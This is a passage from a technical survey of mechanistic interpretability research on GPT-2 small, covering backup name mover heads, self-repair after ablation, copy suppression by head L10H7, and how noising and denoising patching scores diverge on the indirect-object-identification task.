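Here $d_u$ is the change in the logits from removing head $u$ alone, and $d_u^{S}$ is the change from removing it when $S$ is already missing. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change $v$ across the whole vocabulary:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t p_t\,(v_t-\bar v)^2\right], \qquad \bar v = \sum_t p_t v_t,$$

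with $p_t$ standing for the intact model's probability of token $t$. This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by probability and averaged over prompts. Raising every logit by the same amount gives zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The researchers took the three name movers as $S$, ranked the other 141 heads, and used ROC-AUC to measure how highly the eight known backups ranked. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

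| Score used to rank the heads | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score, designed to allow for self-repair | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth of that effect | Both, subtracted | 0.941 |
| Correlation between the head's output size and the name movers' | Intact | 0.93 |
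| Attention from the last token to the indirect object | Intact | 0.96 |

Most of the improvement comes from the subtraction, since some heads have large effects whether or not the name movers are present. But the last two rows show that the backups can be found in the intact model by looking at what they do instead of what the model loses without them. They put 0.19 of their attention on "Mary" on average, compared with 0.03 for other heads. This check requires already knowing what a name mover attends to. The growth score doesn't, but someone still has to specify the main heads.

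The result is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the eight backups by removing the same name movers. The researchers therefore built a second list without removing anything, choosing heads that attend to the indirect object and copy names according to their weights, but contribute little directly in the intact model. Growth scored 0.983 on the five heads in this list, while single-head ablation scored 0.444. Wang and colleagues' list includes three of the five but not L11H1 or L11H6, so it may be incomplete.

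A good ranking does not guarantee a good substitute for the known backups. Only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were on the original list. The researchers removed the name movers along with either these eight heads or the known backups, and the logit difference on each prompt differed between the two cases by 0.99 on average. With eight random heads in place of the highest-ranked ones, the gap was 1.24, not much worse. The match was closer across the whole vocabulary.

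The evidence from other mechanisms is also modest. The researchers tested four groups of main heads, including S-Inhibition and induction heads, and froze each remaining head to measure how much it contributed to the repair. The rank correlation between growth and measured repair averaged 0.123. It was positive for all four groups and highest for the name movers, at 0.204.

### Whether ablation switches the backups on

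Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later components respond to the main component all the time, in proportion to its signal. The word "backup" suggests that they wait for the main component to fail, but in this account nothing needs to switch on. When an ablation weakens the signal, their response changes by the same rule.

Testing this requires more than two settings of the main component, because an intact run and an ablated run cannot distinguish a switch from a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues pair each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer. Let $a$ be the main component's activation on the prompt and $a'$ its activation on the partner. With $m = (a + a')/2$ and $\Delta = a' - a$, fixing the activation at a value $v$ gives a "dose" of

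$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 is the normal activation, 0 is the midpoint between the two prompts, and −1 is the partner's activation. At each dose, the researchers measured a later component's contribution $E$ to the correct answer. They replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner prompt, with the main component's dose mirrored there, and recorded how much the margin between the right and wrong answers fell. Between −1 and 1, they found that

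$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

The constant "own" is the part of the later component's contribution that does not depend on the main component's signal, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the contribution responds to that signal. A negative $\gamma$ means the later component contributes more as the main signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such components counterweights.

Suppose a later head has own = 0.4 and $\gamma$ = −0.3. Its contribution is 0.1 in the intact model, 0.4 when the main signal is neutral and 0.7 when that signal is reversed. Someone who compared only the intact and neutral models would see a nearly inactive head become four times as important, although its contribution is the same linear function of the main signal in all three cases.

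The formula also shows that common ablations give very different doses. Let the main component's activation be 3 on a prompt and 1 on its partner, so $m = 2$ and $\Delta = -2$. Setting it to zero gives

$$\lambda = \frac{2(2-0)}{-2} = -2,$$

which goes beyond full reversal. For the partner prompt, $\Delta$ is 2 and the same zero gives a dose of +2, which exaggerates the normal signal instead of removing it. Resampling from these two prompts gives 1 or −1, so it either changes nothing or swaps the answer's signal. The mean of 2 gives exactly 0. But a mean taken over many prompts may not match a particular pair. If the activations are 2.1 and 1.9 and the overall mean is 2.5, the dose is 5, because the formula divides by the small difference between the two activations.

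Ahmad and colleagues tested the account mainly on true-or-false questions in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right answer. They varied these neurons and examined 81 later components, mostly other neurons, whose weights linked them to words about truth or falsity. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. This supports a smooth response but does not prove that it is exactly linear, and the response levelled off beyond full reversal.

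### The dose account on the IOI circuit

Ahmad and colleagues also applied the test to GPT-2 small, with L9H6 and L9H9 as the main components. Both are in layer 9, so they can affect only heads in layers 10 and 11. Seven of the ten heads they could affect fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights.

L11H10, a negative name mover, at first appeared to be an exception to the account. Its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed, and a straight line explained only 41% of the variation. When the researchers controlled L10H7 along with the two name movers, a straight line explained 97%. L11H10 had been responding to L10H7 as well as to the name movers, so its behavior supports the account.

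Across the ten heads, the strength of the response correlated at 0.818 with how strongly each head's query weights could read the name movers' output. The correlations for key and value weights were weak and negative. This suggests that the name movers' output affects where later heads attend, though ten heads are too few to establish it. If so, a backup head could attend more to "Mary" when that output disappears.

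The median dose under mean ablation was roughly neutral, at 0.03 for L9H6 and −0.00 for L9H9. But the dose for individual pairs of prompts fell outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40% of cases with L9H6 and 8% with L9H9. So mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues preferred to zero ablation, often does more than remove a name mover's signal.

The partial ablations in *Conditional Co-Ablation* are separate evidence that the backups respond gradually. The researchers scaled down the three name movers in steps of a quarter and measured the average effect of also ablating a backup. This effect rose almost linearly, from 0.047 in the intact model to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. However, these are averages over eight heads and many prompts. If each head switched on at a different point on each prompt, the average could look just as smooth.

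Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out components that are truly dormant until an ablation activates them. They tested few heads, and how many fit their account depends on the method. With the reference values they used for the true-or-false questions, all ten heads passed, though the predictions for the intermediate doses were less accurate. Their account does fit the fact that the eight backups, despite their name, already contribute 0.57 to the logit difference when the name movers are intact.

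### How much of the repair is normalisation

Estimates of normalisation's share range from almost nothing to nearly a third, but they come from different interventions and measure different things.

| Source | Intervention | Quantity measured | Share due to normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resampling one head on ordinary text | Self-repair in the correct token's logit | Possibly 30% |
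| *Conditional Co-Ablation* | Zeroing three name movers on IOI prompts | Growth in the backups' ablation effects | About 19% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Moving one or two neurons towards the opposite answer | Change in later components' contributions | At most 4.5% |

Resampling or zeroing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, whereas giving a neuron its value from a matched prompt barely changes the vector's length. In the three models that Ahmad and colleagues checked, a full swap changed the normalisation factor by less than 3% in every case but one, where the change was 8%.

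Normalisation can explain a good deal of self-repair in a single logit but very little in the IOI measure, which is the difference between the two names' logits. In the earlier example, a factor of 1.02 added 0.30 to a logit of 15. The same factor would add only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56, because it enlarges both names' logits and most of the gain cancels.

Ahmad and colleagues also point out that normalisation multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it cannot make a contribution against the right answer count in its favour. Several components in their experiments did switch from one to the other, which rules out normalisation as the main cause there. This result does not affect Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text.

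### What a small ablation effect can show

If removing a head barely changes the logit difference, the model can do without that head on those prompts, given that replacement value. That is enough for someone who wants to delete the head, but it is poor evidence about what the head does in the intact model. The name movers directly contribute 2.52 to the logit difference, yet ablating them together changes it by only 0.28.

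Comparing a head's direct contribution with its ablation effect takes little extra compute, because the direct contribution needs no modified run. When the direct contribution is large and the ablation effect is small, self-repair is the likely reason. Freezing the later heads at their outputs from the intact run then shows how much the model would have lost if they had not responded, although the MLPs and the final normalisation can still compensate unless the experimenter freezes them too.

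When both numbers are small, the head may still matter once other heads are removed. The backup L10H6 directly contributes only 0.07 in the intact model, but 0.21 after the name movers are removed. Detecting such a head requires removing it together with the heads it might replace. For one choice of main heads, scoring all 141 candidates this way takes 283 ablated runs over the prompts, which is feasible in GPT-2 small. A different choice can give a different ranking. With three random heads in place of the name movers, the known backups ranked no better than chance. A null result from a joint ablation is therefore stronger evidence than one from a single ablation, but only for the combinations tested.

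## Head L10H7: the three tests combined on a head that suppresses names

On IOI prompts, L10H7 lowers the logit of the right answer. Wang and colleagues called it a negative name mover, which describes its effect on their prompts but doesn't explain why training would produce a head that makes the model worse at the task. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, looked for an explanation in ordinary text. Models often guess that a word from earlier in the text will come next, and many of these guesses are wrong. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 mainly lowers the logits of such guesses, and they describe the process in three steps:

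1. Earlier layers predict a word that is already in the context. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. L10H7 attends from the current position to the earlier "love".
3. Its output lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

*All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post about the project by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, reports that ablating L10H7 makes the model complete the phrase as "love and love". On an IOI prompt, the same steps work against the right answer, "Mary". The name movers in layer 9 promote "Mary", so L10H7 attends to that name and lowers its logit, but not by enough to change the model's answer.

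### The head's effect on ordinary text

McDougall and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the model's training data, and replaced L10H7's output with its mean. Ablating only the head's direct route to the logits raised the average loss by 0.0102, from a baseline of about 3.03. Ablating only the indirect routes through later layers raised it by 0.0016. Most of the head's benefit therefore comes from what it writes directly to the logits, which a vocabulary projection can describe.

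About half of the small indirect effect passes through L11H10, the other negative name mover. L11H10 also suppresses copying, so it suppresses a word less when L10H7 has already lowered that word's logit. If L10H7 is removed, L11H10 partly compensates.

The researchers then sampled from the 5% of predictions where L10H7 helped most, which account for half of its total benefit. They counted a prediction as copy suppression if a word from the context was among the model's top ten predictions just before L10H7, was one of the two words L10H7 attended to most, and was one of the ten whose logits it lowered most. They found the model's predictions before L10H7 with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at that point. In the sample, 80% of predictions met all three conditions. In one example, the model was about to continue "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess"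 with "Adobe", but the correct word was "passwords".

This sample contains only cases where the head helps. Across all the text, L10H7 makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better. The 80% figure therefore shows how the head produces its largest benefits, but not what it does in other cases.

### What the head writes and where it attends

The weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on a choice of examples. McDougall and colleagues computed the OV table for the whole vocabulary, using the token embeddings after the first MLP, $E'$, in place of the original ones. This substitution is reasonable because the later layers seem to make little use of the original embeddings. When McDougall and colleagues deleted them from the residual stream just after that MLP, the average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

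A head that suppresses copying should have large negative numbers on the table's diagonal. For 84.70% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten that L10H7 would suppress most when attending to it. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "their". An earlier "of" gives little reason to expect another one next, so there may be little copying of these words to suppress.

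To test whether this result holds in real runs, the researchers found places in OpenWebText where L10H7 gave a word at least 10% of its attention. The word was among the ten most suppressed tokens in 78.24% of these cases. In 42% of cases it was among the ten but not first, and then the most suppressed token was usually a close relative, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". L10H7 therefore seems to suppress a word's variants along with the word itself.

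A second table tests whether the head attends to words that the model is about to predict. It uses the head's QK matrix:

$$Q = U^{T}\,W_{QK}\,E'^{T}.$$

Each row is calculated as if the residual stream at the current position contained only one token's unembedding vector, which represents a model predicting that token and nothing else. Its entries are the attention scores the head would then give to every possible token in the context. In 95.72% of rows, the highest score went to the predicted token itself.

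Because GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, this result could also mean that L10H7 attends to earlier copies of the current word, as duplicate token heads do. McDougall and colleagues therefore recomputed the table with $E'$ on both sides, which represents the current word in the form that later layers normally receive. The match between a token and itself became much weaker for L10H7 but stronger for L3H0, a duplicate token head. This supports the view that L10H7 attends to predicted words rather than repetitions of the current one.

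### Deleting everything except copy suppression

The two tables describe the head under idealised conditions. To measure how much of its real behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that removes everything else L10H7 does. The ablation has two parts, which can also be used separately.

The QK part limits which positions the head can carry information from. At each position, the researchers rank the earlier tokens by how strongly the model is predicting them just before L10H7. They keep what the head reads from the top 5% and replace the rest with averages.

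The OV part limits what the head can write. Let $r_s$ be the vector that the head moves from an earlier token $s$, and let $u_s$ be that token's unembedding vector. The researchers replace $r_s$ with

$$\tilde r_s = \min\!\left(0,\ \frac{r_s\cdot u_s}{\lVert u_s\rVert^2}\right)u_s .$$

This keeps only the part of the vector that lowers the token's own logit. If the head promotes the token, nothing remains. In the prompt "All's fair in love and", the head can still attend to "love" and lower its logit, but attending to "love" can no longer raise or lower the logits of other words, except those with similar unembedding vectors.

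The researchers measured how far each ablation moved the model's predictions from their original values, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averaged over OpenWebText. They compared the result with mean ablation of the head's whole direct effect:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{preserving}}}{\bar D_{\text{mean}}}.$$

If mean ablation gives a divergence of 0.10 and the preserving ablation gives 0.023, then copy suppression explains 77% of the effect. The actual results were:

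| Restriction on L10H7 | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Only strongly predicted tokens as sources (QK part) | 95.2% |
| Only suppression of the source token (OV part) | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |

Restricting where the head reads from removes little of its effect, so most of the unexplained effect comes from what it writes. Some of that may be the suppression of related words, which the OV restriction mostly removes. In the 1% of predictions that mean ablation damaged most, the two restrictions together preserved 88.1% of the effect.

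The preserving ablation tests a proposed role more strictly than deleting the head does. Deleting L10H7 shows that the model uses the head's output, which is consistent with almost any account of what that output does. The preserving ablation deletes whatever the proposed account leaves out, so a wrong or incomplete account produces a measurable difference from the intact model. It also uses examples from ordinary text, where a role that exists only on IOI prompts would explain very little.

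The 76.9% score should be compared with the scores of other heads, rather than with zero. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same restrictions to the other heads in layers 9 to 11, they often recovered more than 50% of the effect. No other head scored as high as L10H7, but a score of 50% or 60% would be weak evidence that a head suppresses copying. The researchers also refined the ablation by looking for cases of apparent copy suppression that it missed and adjusting it to include them. This is a sensible way to develop an account, but it may somewhat inflate the final score.

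The score also depends on the metric. KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely words. If a head halves a word's probability from 0.1% to 0.05%, the divergence is only about 0.0002, but the loss rises by 0.69 if that word is correct. Copy suppression explained 82% of L10H7's effect when measured by the average change in loss, but only 45% when measured by the absolute change, which stops helpful and harmful effects from cancelling. Copy suppression therefore explains most of the head's effect on the words that the model considers likely, but much less of its effect on individual losses.

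### What the head reads from the residual stream

The QK part of the ablation keeps tokens that the model is predicting, but does not show how L10H7 detects a prediction. The QK table suggests that L10H7 reads the predicted word's unembedding vector, and McDougall and colleagues believed this for much of the project.

The researchers changed their minds after a more direct test. To compute how much attention L10H7 should give to an earlier word, they kept only the component of the query along that word's unembedding vector. With the head's output left unrestricted, this preserved only 25% of the head's effect. The test often failed on proper nouns and related words, so the researchers added the unembedding vectors of each word's variants and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. The figure rose to 61% on text they had not used for fitting, but this version has about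 100,000 fitted numbers, which makes it a much more complicated account than the original.

In most of the remaining large failures, the head attended most to a capitalised word, so the model was probably still suppressing a copy that the method failed to detect. The evidence that L10H7 attends to predicted words is therefore strong, but the unembedding vector is only part of the signal that directs it to them. The QK table could not have shown this, because its query side contains only unembedding vectors.

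### The negative heads' share of self-repair

The negative name movers contribute to self-repair because they have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. To measure their share, McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers on IOI prompts and compared every later component's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$). A component's share of the repair is

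$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)} .$$

L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39% of the net change. Components whose contributions fell reduce that net change, which makes the other components' shares larger.

A patching experiment links this change to the name movers. The researchers replaced only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers, using activations from prompts with three unrelated names. Before the patch, L10H7 attended much more to "Mary" than to the first "John". The patch reduced this gap in attention to 0.08 for L10H7 and to 0.0006 for L11H10.

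The backup name movers respond in the opposite way. McDougall and colleagues multiplied the name movers' OV matrices with later heads' QK matrices for 141 names and found that backup heads attend less to a name when a name mover is copying it. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads therefore attend more to "Mary" and copy it.

The backup heads do not seem to detect the name movers' copying through the unembedding vector for "Mary". When the researchers removed this direction from the name movers' output before it entered later heads' queries, most backup heads' contributions barely changed. Adding more of the direction to a backup head's query did not reliably reduce its attention to "Mary", although adding L9H9's full output did. The negative heads did attend more to "Mary" when the researchers strengthened the direction. But even for L10H7, the rest of the name movers' output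 contributed slightly more than this direction to its preference for "Mary" over "John".

Projecting L9H9's output onto the vocabulary correctly shows that it promotes "Mary", but the backup heads respond mainly to other parts of the same vector, which is a serious limit on vocabulary projection. McDougall and colleagues did not identify what those parts represent. They suggest sparse autoencoders, which they had not used, as one way to find out.

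### One head with several task-based names

L10H7 had also seemed to have a special role outside the IOI task. Olsson and colleagues had earlier described "anti-induction" heads, which lower the logit of the token that would continue a repeated sequence. On repeated random tokens, L10H7 does this more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small.

In the conference version of *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) compared heads from several model families on both tasks. Among heads that suppressed the right answer on both, scores on the two tasks were strongly correlated. They conclude that studying either task alone could give the false impression that these heads use details of the task.

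In a third task, the same heads helped the model give true answers. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model usually repeated the false answer and gave the true one only 4% of the time. L10H7 and L11H10 favoured the true answer more than any other heads did. When the researchers multiplied these two heads' attention to the false answer by five, the model gave the true answer about half the time.

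Ortu and colleagues recognised that the heads work by lowering "Google", since they do not raise "Apple". But their prompts cannot show whether the heads suppress only false statements or any word the model is about to copy. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities by putting the true answer in the opening statement. If the heads targeted falsehoods, strengthening them should have done little harm. Instead, the model gave the true answer less than 90% of the time when the researchers multiplied the attention by five, and less than 70% when they multiplied it by ten.

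The subject of the sentence contained the true answer in 62% of the original prompts. With the attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of those prompts but on only 23% of the others. Suppressing the false word may often have just let the model copy a different word from the prompt.

| Prompts | Word that L10H7 suppresses | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | The right name | Negative name mover |
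| Repeated random tokens | The right next token | Anti-induction head |
| A false statement, then its opening again | The false answer | Support for facts |
| Ordinary text | A predicted word from the context | Copy suppression |

In each of the first three rows, the head does much the same thing, and the task determines whether the word it suppresses is right or wrong. A name based on one task can therefore describe the prompts as much as the head. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the two heads' role in GPT-2 small after removing many prompts about facts the model had not learned. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, they found much less specialisation among heads.

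### Why suppression might develop

McDougall and colleagues offer three possible reasons why training produces heads that suppress copying. The heads may stop the model from becoming overconfident, since L10H7 makes predictions less certain while most heads make them more certain. They may correct crude copying by earlier layers. Or they may offset a side effect of GPT-2 using the same vectors to represent input words and to predict output words, which makes the current word seem like a likely next word. The last reason cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate vectors for input and output.

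For the second explanation, they proposed checking whether suppression appears during training at about the same time as copying. Dahiya and Blondin later provided relevant evidence from Pythia-160M, where they found that L8H9 is the head that most suppresses the repeated name at the end of training. Earlier in training, when the model's preference for the repeated name was strongest, other heads were already copying that name, but L8H9 gave less than 1% of its attention to the name's second mention. A thousand training steps later, as that preference began to weaken, L8H9 gave the second mention 85% of its attention.

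They also put the fully trained weights of L8H9 into the early model. The average logit difference rose from −0.753 to 0.849, about 35% of the way to its final value. Suppression helps this model on IOI prompts because L8H9 attends to the repeated name, whereas L10H7 in GPT-2 small attends to the correct name.

The order of events fits the idea that suppression develops to correct copying, but does not prove it. Dahiya and Blondin leave open whether copying has to come first or the training data happens to produce that order. They also did not test L8H9 on ordinary text, so it may not suppress copying as broadly as L10H7 does.

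*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a case that the correction theory does not fit well. In small models trained to sort lists, one head copies tokens while another attends to the same tokens and suppresses them. The heads run in parallel, so the suppressing head cannot be responding to the copying head's output. It seems to make small adjustments to the copying head's effect. In GPT-2 small, the process starts with detecting an earlier prediction, but the sorting models show that a head can learn to suppress what another head copies even without that step.

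## Patching scores that depend on what other heads are doing

L10H7 suppresses "Mary" because the name movers promote it, so its effect on the answer should change when the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured that change by noising. Replacing only L10H7's output with its value on a p_ABC prompt raised the logit difference by 1.25, so the head was hurting the answer. When they had already replaced the three name movers' outputs in the same way, replacing L10H7's output lowered the logit difference by 0.27, so the head was helping.

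Every patching score comes from some such setting, which is the original prompt for noising and the counterfactual prompt for denoising.

### Two heads joined by OR or AND

Heimersheim and Nanda use toy circuits to show how much the setting can matter. Suppose heads A and B each output 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. The model's result $Y$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. An OR circuit needs only one of the heads to get the right answer, while an AND circuit needs both. The third row of the table adds a circuit that averages the two heads' outputs.

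| Circuit | $Y$, original run | $Y$ after noising A | $Y$, counterfactual run | $Y$ after denoising A | Noising score of A | Denoising score of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the OR circuit, noising A has no effect because B still supplies the answer, while denoising A fully restores the answer. In the AND circuit, noising A removes the answer, while denoising A has no effect because B still has its counterfactual value. B gets the same scores as A in each circuit.

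Redundant heads behave like an OR circuit, while heads that depend on each other behave like an AND circuit. To illustrate the AND case, Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". If the counterfactual prompts consist of random words, noising finds both components, but denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron's stored output was computed from both correct words, whereas restoring the head alone brings back "Nobel" without "Peace". Denoising therefore tends to favour components near the end of a chain.

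Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this difference to sort the connections inside GPT-2 small. They searched for an IOI circuit once by noising and once by denoising, then labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and additive if both did. Almost all the OR connections into a component came from heads with the same function in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while the AND connections usually came from heads with different functions. This is expected if heads with OR connections to the same component are redundant and those with AND connections work together.

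If one search keeps many more connections than the other, some additive connections get the wrong label, so Chen and colleagues made the two circuits the same size.

Their study also explains why automated searches can give unstable results. A search that removes connections one at a time by noising discards whichever half of an OR pair it tests first, because the other half still works, and then keeps the half it tests second. Chen and colleagues ran one such search on IOI with different random seeds and kept 1,000 connections each time. The distance between the resulting circuits was about 22 connections greater with noising alone than with noising and denoising combined.

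### Noising as denoising plus an interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a formula for the gap between the two scores. It uses four runs of the model. Let $Y(p,q)$ be the logit difference when the model processes prompt $p$ but the head under test has the output it would have on prompt $q$. With $o$ for the original prompt and $c$ for the counterfactual, the runs are:

- $Y(o,o)$, the original run;
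- $Y(c,c)$, the counterfactual run;
- $Y(o,c)$, the noised run;
- $Y(c,o)$, the denoised run.

The two patching effects are

$$N = Y(o,o) - Y(o,c), \qquad D = Y(c,o) - Y(c,c),$$

and the interaction is

$$I = Y(o,o) - Y(c,o) - Y(o,c) + Y(c,c).$$

Adding $D$ and $I$ cancels $Y(c,o)$ and $Y(c,c)$ and leaves $N$, so

$$N = D + I .$$

In the OR circuit, $I = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, and the formula gives $0 = 1 - 1$. In the AND circuit, $I = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, and it gives $1 = 0 + 1$. In the averaging circuit, $I = 1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0 = 0$, so the two scores are equal.

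Vaidyanathan and colleagues call $D$ the pure indirect effect and $N$ the natural indirect effect, terms they take from causal mediation analysis. "Pure" means that everything around the head keeps its counterfactual value, so only the head carries the change. The name doesn't make $D$ the head's true importance, because the formula is an identity that holds for any network, and one could equally well start from $N$ and subtract $I$. The size of $I$ in practice is an empirical question.

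### How far the two rankings agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of several models by noising and by denoising, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.919 when the counterfactual prompts swapped the two names but only 0.509 with p_ABC prompts. In GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15 with p_ABC prompts. The highest value, 0.996, came from a subject–verb agreement task whose two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural.

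These correlations count every head equally, including the many with almost no effect, whose order may be mostly noise. So a low correlation doesn't by itself show that the two methods disagree about the important heads. But they do disagree about several important heads on IOI with p_ABC prompts.

The choice of prompts affects the size of the interaction, which depends on how much both the head's signal and the signal from the rest of the model change between prompts. Suppose the result is $Y = mb$, where $m$ is the head's signal and $b$ is the signal from the rest of the model, and both are 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the counterfactual. Noising the head lowers $Y$ from 9 to 3, an effect of 6. Denoising it raises $Y$ from 1 to 3, an effect of 2. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 4. With a closer counterfactual on which both signals are 2, the noising effect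 is 9 − 6 = 3, the denoising effect is 6 − 4 = 2 and the interaction is 1. The interaction's share of the noising effect falls from two thirds to one third.

The general result has the same form:

$$I = \delta_M^{T}\,\bar H\,\delta_B .$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that reaches later layers without passing through the head. The matrix $\bar H$ holds the average second derivatives of the logit difference, so it measures how nonlinear the later layers are. If they were linear, the interaction would be zero no matter how much the prompts differed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the replacement outputs of six heads from the original value to the counterfactual one, and the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

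Using very similar prompts reduces the interaction but can also hide part of the mechanism. When the names are swapped, both prompts still repeat a name, so none of the circuit's four induction heads would rank in the top 26 by noising.

Artificial test models can also hide the problem. Some benchmarks for circuit-finding methods use Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 Tracr models and found practically no interaction anywhere in 99 of them. A patching method that succeeds on these models may therefore do worse on a trained model.

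### Backup heads and duplicate-token heads

The next table gives the effects of eight heads in GPT-2 small on the logit difference, averaged over 1,000 pairs of IOI and p_ABC prompts. A positive effect means that the head's original output helps the right answer. The ranks cover all 144 heads, from most helpful to most harmful. Small mismatches in the sums come from rounding.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
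|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
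| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Noising underrates heads whose work other heads can do. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. Replacing the output of L9H6, a name mover, in the original run even raises the logit difference, by 0.473, so a search by noising would class it with the most harmful heads. Wang and colleagues froze the later heads and measured only L9H6's direct effect, which is how they found that it helps.

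Denoising underrates heads that affect the output through other heads. The nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads all rank in the top 26 by noising, but only L5H5 does by denoising. The p_ABC prompts contain no repeated name for these heads to detect. They usually contain neither "Mary" nor "John" either, so even when patching restores the repetition signal, the name movers have no useful name to attend to. L9H9 avoids this problem because its restored output already contains "Mary".

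A negative interaction might suggest that a head is redundant with the name movers, but the sign doesn't identify which other heads are involved. To find out, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced heads together. They define the cross-interaction $X$ of heads A and B by

$$N(A,B) = N(A) + N(B) + X(A,B),$$

where $N(A,B)$ is the effect of noising both. In the OR circuit, noising both heads costs 1 and noising either alone costs nothing, so $X = 1$. In the AND circuit, each head alone already costs 1 and both together still cost 1, so $X = -1$. These signs are the reverse of those of $I$, since $X$ measures how much more a head matters once the other is gone.

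For three of the four backups that resemble name movers (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0), the cross-interaction with the name movers as a group was at most 0.02 in size. Removing the name movers hardly changed how much these backups mattered, so their negative interactions must come mostly from elsewhere in the model. When the name movers were removed, L10H2's noising effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, even though its interaction was only −0.07, and L11H2 switched from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). Scoring one head at a time couldn't have shown which backups respond to the name movers.

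Positive interactions are ambiguous too. All 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head with a previous token, duplicate token or induction head have negative cross-interactions, as in an AND circuit. The negative name movers also have positive $I$, but their cross-interactions with the S-Inhibition heads are positive. Replacing L8H6 reduces the harm that L10H7 does from 1.25 to 0.62, presumably because the name movers then promote "Mary" less. AND and OR are therefore useful extreme cases, but they don't cover every way heads affect one another.

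### Removing 26 heads hurts more than removing all 144

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also replaced the outputs of whole groups of heads at every position with their p_ABC values:

| Heads replaced | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the IOI circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Replacing all the heads did less damage than replacing the circuit alone, and this held for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. With the circuit intact, replacing the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so they were helping the answer. With the circuit already replaced, replacing them too raised the logit difference by about 1.08, so they were then pushing towards the wrong name.

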